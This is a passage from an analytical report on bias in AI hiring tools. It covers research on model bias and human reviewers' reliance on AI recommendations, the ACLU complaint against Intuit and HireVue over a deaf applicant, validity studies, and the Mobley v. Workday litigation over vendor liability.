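They left the rest of the activation unchanged. They made the same correction for sex and applied both whenever the model read a résumé. On the four open models they tested, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The correction also worked on the college networks, although they had derived it from separate artificial examples that did not rely on colleges. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

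This remedy is more promising than adding more instructions, but an employer cannot apply it to a model it can access only through a company's website or programming interface. Karvonen and Marks did not test it for age or disability bias, or test whether the models chose good candidates. Most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description, so the models had little information for judging suitability.

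Other researchers have found much less bias, or bias in the opposite direction. In the 2026 tests by Yashwant and colleagues, most gaps were within tolerance. Webster cites a study by Kassir and colleagues of about 400,000 candidates on a commercial assessment platform. The impact ratios were 0.93 for Black candidates compared with white candidates and 0.98 for women compared with men. The study's researchers have ties to the platform, and averages across 60 models can hide adverse impact in some of them, as the pymetrics averages did. Webster also cites an experiment by Wilson and Caliskan in which models preferred résumés with white-associated names in 85% of tests.

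These results are compatible, because the researchers tested different models with different prompts and jobs. The models in the experiments by Webster and by Karvonen and Marks date from mid-2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so readers shouldn't assume the percentages hold for current tools. The finding that a small change in the set-up can create or remove a gap is more likely to last. An employer should therefore test the configuration it uses, and retest it after each change.

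### A deaf applicant's video interview

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC against the software company Intuit and the interview vendor HireVue. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) concerns D.K., a deaf Indigenous (Pawnee) woman who speaks English with a deaf accent.

According to the complaint, D.K. had worked for Intuit every tax season since 2019, first helping customers and then leading a team that supported about 400 tax associates. She earned a bonus every year. Intuit's software for checking whether staff followed their scripts misinterpreted her speech and marked her down, so the company moved her from phone calls to text chat. In 2023 she told the head of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants.

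In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit sent her a link to a HireVue interview. She asked for a human captioner. Intuit replied that the software had subtitles she could turn on, but she found no such option when she started the interview. For about a dozen recorded video questions, she relied on her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. Intuit rejected her in August. In September she received feedback advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

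The ACLU alleges that HireVue's software probably transcribed the applicant's speech badly and then scored the faulty transcript. It cites a study in which speech recognition systems got half the words wrong, on average, for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. It also alleges that such systems perform worse for Indigenous speakers of English.

Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told the trade publication HR Dive that the complaint rests on a false assumption, because Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment" in this interview. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

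If Friedman is right, the allegation about automated scoring fails. The ACLU's evidence for it is indirect. The ACLU describes what HireVue's product can do, and D.K. inferred from the feedback's sender address and generic wording that software had written it. In her account for the ACLU of Oklahoma, she also criticises "the people interpreting the HireVue results". But the captioning allegation doesn't depend on whether software or a person scored her answers, because a person watching the recording could also have marked her down for misunderstanding a question she could not hear.

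It is unclear what has happened to the complaint since then. Neither agency seems to have announced a finding, and the allegations remain unproven.

### Accommodation is owed to a person

A reasonable accommodation is a change to a job or hiring process that gives a disabled person a fair chance to show what she can do, such as human captioning, extra time, or a live interview instead of a recorded one. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers to provide it unless it would cause undue hardship. The EEOC has withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring, but as HR Dive notes, the ADA still applies, and an employer can be liable even if a vendor built the tool.

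An employer cannot satisfy its duty to accommodate disabled applicants with a good group average. Suppose it interviews 30% of its disabled applicants and 30% of everyone else, which gives an impact ratio of 1.0. A deaf applicant who asked for captions and was entitled to them still has a claim if she didn't get them, because other disabled applicants' success doesn't help her understand the questions.

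The duty also works badly if applicants don't know what the screening will involve or whom to ask. The ACLU says that Intuit's invitation to D.K. did not mention accommodations and gave an email address only for technical support. She knew how to make a request because she already worked there, but she was afraid to ask Intuit to waive the video interview in case it hurt her chances. An outside applicant would have known less about how to ask and perhaps been more afraid to do so.

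Audits could still reveal that a tool tends to exclude disabled people, but most would miss it because disabilities vary so much. A timed game may disadvantage someone with limited use of her hands but not a deaf person, while a spoken interview may do the reverse. Suppose 10,000 people apply, including 20 who are deaf, and the tool selects 30% of hearing applicants but only two of the deaf ones. The impact ratio is 0.33, but the z-score is 1.95, just short of statistical significance. If the auditor combines the 20 deaf applicants with 480 who have other disabilities and are selected at the usual 30%, the ratio for disabled applicants is 0.97.

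The auditor may not know which applicants are disabled, because many prefer not to say and the ADA generally bars employers from asking before they make a conditional job offer. A swap test avoids this problem by adding a disability to an invented résumé, as Yashwant and colleagues did. But it shows only how the tool responds to the mention of a disability, and a speech recogniser can fail a deaf applicant who never mentions being deaf.

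A more recent complaint came in October, when the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate the vendor Criteria Corporation over Emotify, an assessment in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU alleges that Emotify closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and so probably counts as a medical examination, which employers may not require before making a job offer. If the ACLU is right, using the test at that stage would be unlawful even if autistic applicants passed at the same rate as everyone else. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday also includes a disability claim, according to WFTV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

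### Does a higher score mean better work?

An employer needs a validity study to find out whether a tool measures the right thing. The study starts with a job analysis, which involves observing and interviewing people who do the job, then listing their tasks and the skills those tasks require. If the tool asks applicants to perform one of those tasks, such as completing a tax return, the employer can defend it by showing that the task represents the work. A tool that infers skills from the wording of a résumé or from video answers needs evidence that its scores are related to job performance.

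To get that evidence, the employer scores a group of applicants, hires some, ideally without looking at the scores, and measures their job performance some months later. It then calculates the correlation r between scores and performance, which is 0 if the scores are useless and 1 if they predict perfectly. The performance measure needs as much scrutiny as the tool, since a supervisor's ratings may contain the same prejudice as the biased labels discussed earlier.

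Scores also have to be reliable. Webster cites an audit by Rhea and colleagues of two personality-prediction tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, whose results changed substantially with irrelevant details such as the résumé's file format. A score that depends on file format cannot be a good measure of personality. Repeatability alone is not enough, because a constant score, such as Grok's 92, cannot distinguish between candidates.

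Small studies give imprecise estimates of how well a tool predicts job performance. If the correlation is 0.30 among 40 hires, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.56, so the tool may have no predictive value. With the same correlation among 400 hires, the interval is 0.21 to 0.39.

Most employers don't hire people with low scores, and this makes r smaller among employees than it would be among all applicants. If the applicants' scores are k times as spread out as the employees' scores, the usual correction is

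r(all applicants) = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

With r = 0.20 and k = 2, the corrected figure is 0.38. The correction assumes that score and performance are related in the same way among low scorers, whose work nobody has seen. A vendor that reports only the corrected figure makes its tool look nearly twice as predictive as it was in the data the vendor collected.

Even a strong correlation applies only to the kind of job and the kind of people in the study. Suppose a vendor validates a video interview on 400 managers, four of whom are deaf, and finds a correlation of 0.30. If the deaf managers' scores were pure noise, the overall correlation would fall by only about 0.003. The vendor could truthfully call the interview validated, but an employer would still have no evidence that it works for someone like D.K.

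A screening tool has to suit the job as well as the applicant. According to the complaint, D.K. led her team mostly through written messages and captioned video calls. To justify assessing her on spoken answers to a recorded voice, Intuit would need evidence that such answers predict how well someone manages a remote team. Intuit already had three seasons of her performance figures from the job one level below, which were probably a better guide.

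## Human reviewers who see a biased recommendation

Employers and vendors often answer doubts about a screening tool by saying that a person makes the final decision. Workday argues in court that its customers' recruiters decide, Colorado law provides for human review, and EU law restricts decisions made by software alone. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. These safeguards help an applicant only if the reviewer notices and corrects a bad recommendation, and researchers have now tested whether reviewers do.

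### Five candidates in four minutes

*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues from the University of Washington and Indiana University, analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States recruited through an online panel. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three candidates to interview. The jobs covered 16 occupations, eight well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and eight low paid, such as housekeeper.

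Two of the five candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. All four were men, and other people had rated their work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers recorded which group got two places.

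The researchers wrote the recommendations but presented them as a computer's. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. Strongly biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured either white candidates or the other group, about as often as three real language models had favoured white candidates in a ranking test. Each participant did one round without advice, then three rounds with neutral, moderate and strong advice in random order.

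The table shows how often the advice favoured white candidates, and how often participants gave them two of the three places.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs (advice, participants) | Low-paid jobs (advice, participants) |
|---|---|---|
| None | –, 49% | –, 41% |
| Neutral | 50%, 49% | 50%, 54% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 74%, 75% | 77%, 70% |
| Strong, for white candidates | 100%, 90% | 100%, 85% |
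| Moderate, against white candidates | 26%, 25% | 24%, 23% |
| Strong, against white candidates | 0%, 9% | 0%, 14% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and followed most of the strong bias. When the advice strongly favored white candidates for well-paid jobs, the 90% figure means that about 95% of qualified white candidates got an interview, compared with 55% of other qualified candidates, an impact ratio of 0.58. The lowest ratio the design allowed was 0.50.

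However, the participants lost nothing by following the advice. Letting a recommendation break the tie is sensible when four candidates are equally good, and the experiment does not show whether people would also have accepted a weak candidate over a strong one. Participants also could not have recognised the moderate bias from one shortlist. If a tool favours white candidates in 74% of shortlists, a reviewer needs to see about 17 shortlists before the difference from 50% is statistically significant. A recruiter who fills a few vacancies a year will not see that many, though her employer might.

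Participants who called the recommendations unimportant were still influenced by them. Strong advice in line with racial stereotypes changed their choices by only 4 percentage points on average, but equally strong advice against the stereotypes changed them by 49. These participants seem to have resisted the bias they expected without noticing bias in the opposite direction.

Taking an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise often used in bias training, before seeing the résumés appeared to help. Participants who did so made choices that followed racial stereotypes about 13% less. The evidence is limited because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant and people's test scores did not predict their choices. The change was in which group they favoured for which kind of job, and Wilson and colleagues did not show that people who had taken the test relied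 less on the software.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from HR and half from banking. The HR professionals chose whom to hire from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, and the professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had got more sums right. The bankers chose whom to lend to.

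A third of the professionals had no software. Another third saw grades from a "generic" system that used sex and nationality in its predictions and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

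The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, in their conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

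Their independence did not prevent discrimination. With the generic system, the professionals were less likely to choose Italian applicants than when they worked alone. The change was larger among Italian professionals, who had not disadvantaged Italians without the software. The effect by sex is less clear. Working alone, the professionals had favoured women, and the generic system pushed them towards men. The report's summary calls the result a bias against women, but its detailed analysis finds that only male professionals switched to favouring men. According to that analysis, the system reduced the disadvantage to men across the whole sample. If so, a biased tool partly offset a human preference by accident, and employers should not rely on that happening.

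With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but bias by nationality remained. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices just as much with either system as without one. An employer that replaces a discriminatory tool with a fair one therefore still has to deal with the reviewers' preferences.

Overriding the software did not improve the hires either. The HR professionals chose people who had solved about 60 sums on average with either system. The generic system's recommended applicants had solved an average of 65, and the fair system's had solved 61, about the same as the average applicant. The professionals therefore lost little in hiring by ignoring the fair system, and an employer might reasonably question whether it was worth buying.

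### Why 90% in one experiment and 55% in the other?

The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. The American participants had to read five résumés under time pressure and had no strong reason to prefer anyone. The European professionals compared two short lists of characteristics, had just stated their own preferences, and stood to gain from a good choice. They also knew that the generic system might discriminate. A warning may make people more sceptical, but here it did not focus their scepticism on the biased recommendations.

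Many people do not notice bias unless someone tells them about it. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) gave 260 people biased or unbiased preselections of job applicants, and about 60% of participants did not notice the bias.

None of these experiments closely resembles a recruiter's work. Most of the American participants were not recruiters, and the European professionals judged applicants for an addition task from six facts about each. A recruiter knows the job, may have to answer to a hiring manager for a poor shortlist, and uses the same tool for months. Over that time she might learn where it goes wrong or stop checking it. A few minutes in an online experiment cannot show which is more likely, so the follow rates of 90% and 55% are not reliable estimates for recruiters at work.

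### What recruiters say and do

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States in late 2025. The recruiters overwhelmingly said they were in control of hiring decisions, but many described checking very little. One used a filter for initial screening and said she did not need to double-check whom it removed. Another used a software agent that approved 15% of candidates, and she moved them to the next stage "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she had given the agent its instructions.

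Some of AI's influence came before there was anything to review. Recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and then to summarise the interviews. One recruiter, who put the summaries in the file for the hiring manager, said that people very rarely went back to the transcripts. A manager who compares an AI summary with AI-written criteria may sincerely agree with the software, but her agreement is hardly an independent check.

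The recruiters also described pressure to work faster. One said her company had set a goal of using more AI the following year. When using their own judgement, some recruiters distrust a résumé that matches the job too well, because so many applicants now polish theirs with AI, and they fall back on gut instinct or cultural fit. An applicant whose experience closely matches the job could therefore pass the software screening and then lose the recruiter's trust because of that match.

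These accounts come from 22 volunteers, most of them among 560 people the researchers had approached, so they show how review can fail but not how often. There is evidence in the other direction from the Danish job portal Jobindex, where, as noted earlier, recruiters' choices from an algorithm's list were less skewed towards men than the list itself. When the same recruiters then searched the database themselves, they contacted women at 0.88 times the rate of men, compared with 0.79 for their choices from the list. For everyone they contacted on those jobs, the ratio was 0.85, compared with 0.81 on jobs where recruiters ignored the list.

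Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the algorithm together produce fairer results than either alone. Their evidence that the combination is fairer than the algorithm alone is persuasive, at least on parity between men and women. The evidence that it is fairer than recruiters alone is much weaker, because recruiters chose when to use the algorithm's list, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The published averages imply that the algorithm's ratio was about 0.68 on jobs where recruiters ignored the list and 0.71 where they used it. Much of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 could therefore come from differences between the jobs.

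Conditions at Jobindex were also unusually good for review. The recruiters could not see names or photographs, looked at an average of about 106 CVs per job, and could search beyond the algorithm's list. Women's share rose at each step, from CVs viewed to CVs opened to candidates contacted. This may mean that closer attention helped, but the researchers did not vary how much time recruiters had, so it is not proven.

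### The other 480 applications

Many recruiters see only the ranked list that a tool produces. Suppose the tool ranks 500 applications and a recruiter opens the top 20, or 4%. However carefully she reads those, no person has reviewed the other 480, so the employer can't truthfully say that a human considered every applicant, even though a human chose every interviewee.

Suppose also that 50 of the 500 are well qualified, and that 15 of them are in the top 20. A perfect reviewer would remove the five unsuitable people (false positives) from her list, but she could do nothing for the 35 qualified people below it (false negatives).

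Human review of the tool's shortlist also does little for fairness between groups. If groups A and B each have 250 applicants, and the tool's top 20 contains 16 people from A and four from B, its impact ratio is 0.25. The ratio after review is the tool's ratio multiplied by the reviewer's. A reviewer who treats the groups alike has a ratio of 1.0. If she keeps half of each group, eight people from A and two from B remain, and the ratio is still 0.25. To reach parity, she would have to pass people from B at four times the rate for A.

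### What a useful review requires

The most obvious remedy is to have the reviewer read some of the rejected applications. Wilson and colleagues allowed roughly a minute per qualified résumé to match real working conditions. At that rate, reading all 480 would take eight hours, while a random sample of 40 would take 40 minutes. With 35 qualified people among the 480, the sample would contain about three of them on average and would have about a 96% chance of containing at least one.

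Finding three good candidates in the sample shows that the cutoff or the tool is wrong. The employer then has to lower the cutoff, fix the tool or read more applications, because the finding alone does not help the other 32. An applicant who wants her own rejection reconsidered needs a way to ask for it, since a random sample of 40 gives her only a one-in-twelve chance of being reviewed.

The reviewer also needs to form an opinion before she sees the score. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a better grade made professionals more likely to choose an applicant, even after the researchers accounted for the applicant's characteristics. This is consistent with anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have already seen. Mixing sampled rejections with accepted applications and hiding the scores would reduce the problem, unless the reviewer works only from the software's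 summary. A reviewer who reads a faulty transcript of a deaf applicant's interview will probably repeat the software's mistake. She needs the recording, the original résumé and any objection from the applicant.

Giving reviewers the authority to override the software is harder than giving them information. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed afterwards saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A reviewer whose manager judges her by how many vacancies she closes has little reason to reopen a rejection, even if company policy allows it.

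More reversals do not necessarily mean better review. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, in which a person takes an active part, from "effective" oversight, which improves outcomes. The professionals in the Commission's experiment took an active part, since they departed from the software's advice nearly half the time. Human judgement is not a neutral standard either. In a field experiment on recruitment, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found several cognitive biases in recruiters' assessments that they did not find in the AI's.

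An employer should record each reversal, the reason for it and the applicant's group, but keep the group data away from the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer re-examines 100 rejected men and 100 rejected women, and reinstates 12 of the men and four of the women. An employer that looked only at her overall reversal rate of 8% could be reassured and miss that she reinstated men three times as often as women. With a z-score of 2.1, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The tool may have wrongly rejected more men, or she may have been more willing to give men a second chance. A second reviewer who reads the same 200 applications without names or scores could help the employer find out which.

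## Mobley v. Workday: can applicants sue the software vendor?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 over its applicant screening tools. Workday responds to such complaints by saying that its customers' recruiters make the decisions, and the case will test whether that defense protects a vendor from liability. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco has let most of the claims go ahead, but no court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

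### More than a hundred rejections

Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday and been rejected every time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes four other applicants over 40 who each sent hundreds of applications through Workday and were rejected almost every time. One of them, Jill Hughes, said that some employers rejected her for lacking a minimum requirement that she met, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Because many of his rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, Mobley inferred that software had rejected him.

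How strong Mobley's hundred rejections are as evidence depends on how hard the jobs were to get. Dayton's BIN 1340 reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, which come from a Workday witness, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). They show more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers, or about 7.6 offers for every 100 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had an independent 7.6% chance, only about one applicant in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. If the jobs were more competitive and the chance was 2% each time, 13% of applicants would be. The speed of the rejections suggests that software made them, but a knockout question written by the employer would reject him just as fast as a learned score.

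The dispute now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match is the rating from Strong to Low described at the start of this reference. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters filling a post. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024. An earlier version of the complaint also challenged a connector that allegedly brought the pymetrics games into Workday and learned to recommend fewer people from groups that an employer disfavoured. Workday replied that the connector only gives customers access to other companies' tools.

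### Workday as its customers' agent

Mobley relies on three federal laws. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race and sex, the ADA covers disability, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over. These laws apply to employers, employment agencies and the agents of employers. Mobley was not applying to work for Workday itself, so he had to argue that it was an employment agency, an agent of employers or an indirect employer. The EEOC supported him in a 2024 brief.

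In July 2024 Judge Lin rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency. An employment agency finds workers for employers, whereas Workday mostly sorts people who have already applied. Fetch comes closer to doing an agency's work, since it brings candidates to a recruiter's attention. The judge also dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but she allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday may be its customers' agent.

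She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed over to Workday's software the job of deciding whom to reject, which they used to do themselves. The software was "participating in the decision-making process" and not just applying the employer's criteria by rote. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet. An employer that sorts applicants by age in Excel and refuses to interview anyone above a cutoff is discriminating, but the company that makes Excel is not its agent.

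The difference between a knockout question and a learned score therefore matters for liability as well as for explaining a rejection. A vendor resembles the spreadsheet company if its software applies the employer's own rule, but looks more like an agent if the software assesses applicants itself. A vendor's marketing can undermine its defense on this point. Workday told the court that it does not recommend applicants, and Judge Lin answered by quoting its website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations".

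The practical argument for the agent theory is that if applicants could sue only employers, Mobley would have to bring more than 100 lawsuits, most of them without knowing whether the employer had used a score. Workday counters that each customer decides whether to switch a feature on, how to configure it and whether to use the result. Both arguments can be right, because one employer may reject everyone rated Low while another never looks at the ratings. The 2024 ruling established only that Mobley's allegations were plausible. To win, he needs evidence that customers delegated decisions to the software.

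### The age collective

People who sue together under the ADEA form a "collective", and each must opt in. On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". At this stage the plaintiffs only have to allege plausibly that one policy affected everybody, and approval only means that other potential members receive notice of the case.

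The order defines a denied recommendation in three parts:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

A Low skills match could qualify, and Judge Lin left the parties to work out whether a Fair or Good match would too. The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that the court mostly refers to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it. That vagueness did little harm in 2025, but it matters more now that the court has to decide whether three separate features amount to one policy.

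Workday objected that the members had too little in common. Some lacked the minimum qualifications for jobs they applied for, some left signs of their age off their applications, and some received interviews or offers. Judge Lin replied that the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, which does not depend on whether the applicant would have got the job. An unqualified applicant can therefore ask the court to stop the practice, although her qualifications could affect whether she receives damages.

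Workday also objected to the size of the group. It said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and notices might go to hundreds of millions of people. The judge answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". More than 15,000 people have joined the case.

### Two rulings in 2026

Workday next argued that the ADEA does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, pointing out that Congress had considered amending the law to cover them and had not done so. Judge Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026, noting that the Supreme Court has refused to draw such conclusions from failed amendments. Workday also relied on *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Judge Lin replied that judges may still find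 an agency persuasive, and that the EEOC's longstanding view that applicants are covered persuaded her.

In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing sums up the March order as "not much, carry on" and calls Workday's arguments sketchy. That seems too dismissive, because two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have adopted Workday's reading with all their judges taking part (HR Dive, 2026). The charitable arm of AARP, the American association for older people, also took the case seriously enough to file a brief for the plaintiffs. In July Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from her court, could still side with Workday at the end of the case, and the federal age claims would then fail.

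The plaintiffs are also suing Workday under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. In March Judge Lin dismissed these claims because the complaint did not connect them to California. The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools at its headquarters there, and on 22 June she let the claims proceed, even for plaintiffs who live elsewhere. At a hearing a week earlier, she had called Workday's objection "odd" because it would expose the company to the laws of all 50 states.

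The June ruling also makes a vendor easier to sue. Workday argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that the judge relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision about a company that did medical screenings for employers. Under *Raines*, an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring. Applicants suing under California law therefore need not first prove that hundreds of separate employers broke the law. The state age claims might also survive even if the Ninth Circuit rejects the federal ones.

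Jill Hughes's disability claim followed the same course. She has survived cancer and has asthma, and in March the judge found that the complaint did not explain how software could have discriminated against her for either. Bussing agreed, doubting that a screening tool could detect cancer. The amended complaint alleges that hiring software can detect employment gaps, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, and can mark applicants down for them. In June Judge Lin allowed the claim to continue.

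This theory of discrimination is sound. A year of chemotherapy leaves a gap in a résumé, and a tool that penalises gaps will penalise cancer survivors even if it has no data about their health. But the complaint describes what such tools "can" do, and the ruling did not establish that Workday's tools do it. Workday says its technology looks only at job qualifications. A swap test on the version employers used could settle the point by comparing two applications with the same skills but different employment dates.

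Two other additions failed in June because the plaintiffs had made them without permission. One plaintiff had added a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans. The plaintiffs had also argued that Workday was liable as an employer because it uses the same procedures to hire its own staff.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

Under Title VII, a disparate-impact case has three steps. First, the applicants must show that a specific practice caused a disparity between groups. If they do, the defendant must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicants can still win by showing that the defendant refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have served the same purpose.

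Suppose an employer interviews only people whose skills match is Good or Strong. Of 1,000 white applicants, 500 reach that level, and of 1,000 Black applicants, 300 do, so the impact ratio is 0.60. The applicants also have to show that the rating produced the gap, rather than, for example, an earlier knockout question. The employer then has to show that the rating measures something the job requires, which takes the kind of validity study described earlier. Finally, the applicants might show that one of the listed skills hardly matters, and that dropping it would let 425 Black applicants pass, raising the ratio to 0.85 without lowering the quality of the people hired.

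| Step | Who has to prove it | What a vendor's bias test could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A practice caused a disparity | Applicants | A low ratio helps the applicants. A ratio near 1 helps the vendor, unless pooled data hide a gap. |
| The practice is job-related and necessary | Defendant | Very little, because a bias test does not measure validity. |
| A less discriminatory alternative exists | Applicants | Tests of versions that the vendor did not release may reveal one. |

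The third row deserves more attention because a developer normally tries several versions of a model before choosing one. If its records show that a discarded version predicted performance equally well and had a smaller gap between groups, the applicants can point to that version as their alternative, but the vendor has a good reply if every fairer version was much less accurate.

The defence is easier for age claims, because a defendant under the ADEA only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and applicants cannot defeat that by pointing to a better alternative. The age claim, which 15,000 people have joined, is therefore probably the easiest for Workday to defend against.

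Workday would still have to show that its ratings are job-related, and its argument against a group lawsuit may make that harder. It tells the court that its features differ from customer to customer. But a vendor defending its ratings would want to argue that they measure the same thing everywhere, because one validity study will not cover every employer if their set-ups really are different.

### Bias tests that the plaintiffs cannot see

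Workday has tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the data. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, denied the request. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, she found that the tests were covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice from disclosure to an opponent. She reached this conclusion because Workday had told the court that its lawyers chose the data, that the tests were for legal advice rather than business, and that it had not given the results to a regulator.

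The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by stating in a published "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias. Judge Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside court was not enough to waive the privilege, so Workday can go on mentioning them. In June a spokesperson told HR Dive that the company tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". Jobseekers will naturally take this to mean that the results were good, and the plaintiffs cannot check. If Workday wanted to use favourable results as evidence at trial, though, it would normally have to let the plaintiffs see the underlying tests.

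The ruling is defensible, because a vendor that expects every test to reach a jury may test less, and a company that finds a problem privately can still fix it. However, a private test helps a rejected applicant only if the vendor acts on it, and she cannot find out whether it did. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies put their lawyers in charge of bias testing. If companies do this, outsiders will mostly see the audits that employers must publish by law. The audits New York City requires do not cover age or disability, the grounds for two of the main claims in Mobley.

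Privilege protects the lawyers' tests but not the facts about how applicants fared, so the plaintiffs could in principle calculate the disparities themselves from application records. But Judge Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday's standard contract gives each customer ownership of its data. The contract lets Workday release data under a court order, but the judge did not think this exception gave Workday control of the data, because Workday has no right to obtain the records on demand. A year earlier, Judge Lin had cited the same court-order exception as a reason to expect that Workday could access the data to notify members of the collective.

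The plaintiffs then have to collect records from employers one at a time. Some of the employers they subpoenaed told them to ask Workday instead. Judge Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

She did order Workday to produce the reports on its own workforce that it files with the federal government, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff. The reports may show whether Workday knew of possible disparities. They are a poor substitute for applicant records, since a count of employees by race and sex does not show who applied or how the software assessed them.

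### What each side says the evidence shows

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify the lawsuit as a class action. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. A class normally includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out, so these classes could be far larger than the age collective.

The plaintiffs' central claim is that Workday's AI learns what a good applicant looks like from data on the people its customers already employ, and so could repeat any racial or other bias in how those people were chosen. Workday disputes that it trains its tools this way. The mechanism is realistic, since Pymetrics built models from current employees, as described earlier, but that doesn't show that Workday does the same.

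They also argue that an application can reveal race without stating it. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, and the models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured alumni of Morehouse and one other historically Black college. That result suggests that software can infer race from such details, but we can't predict from this alone which group a tool will disadvantage.

The plaintiffs' best argument for a group lawsuit, which Judge Lin provisionally accepted in 2025, is that whether the software disadvantages older applicants is a single question with the same answer for everyone it scored. She compared the case with one in which women challenged the retailer Costco's promotion practices. Some regions there showed no sign of discrimination, but a common policy could still have caused the overall disparity. Workday's scale also supports a group lawsuit, because at 356 million applications a year, even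 a small bias would affect many people, few of whom could afford to sue alone.

Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the class action and the other asking the judge to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Workday therefore argues that there is no common policy, and that the court would have to examine each job separately to decide whether Workday acted as an agent.

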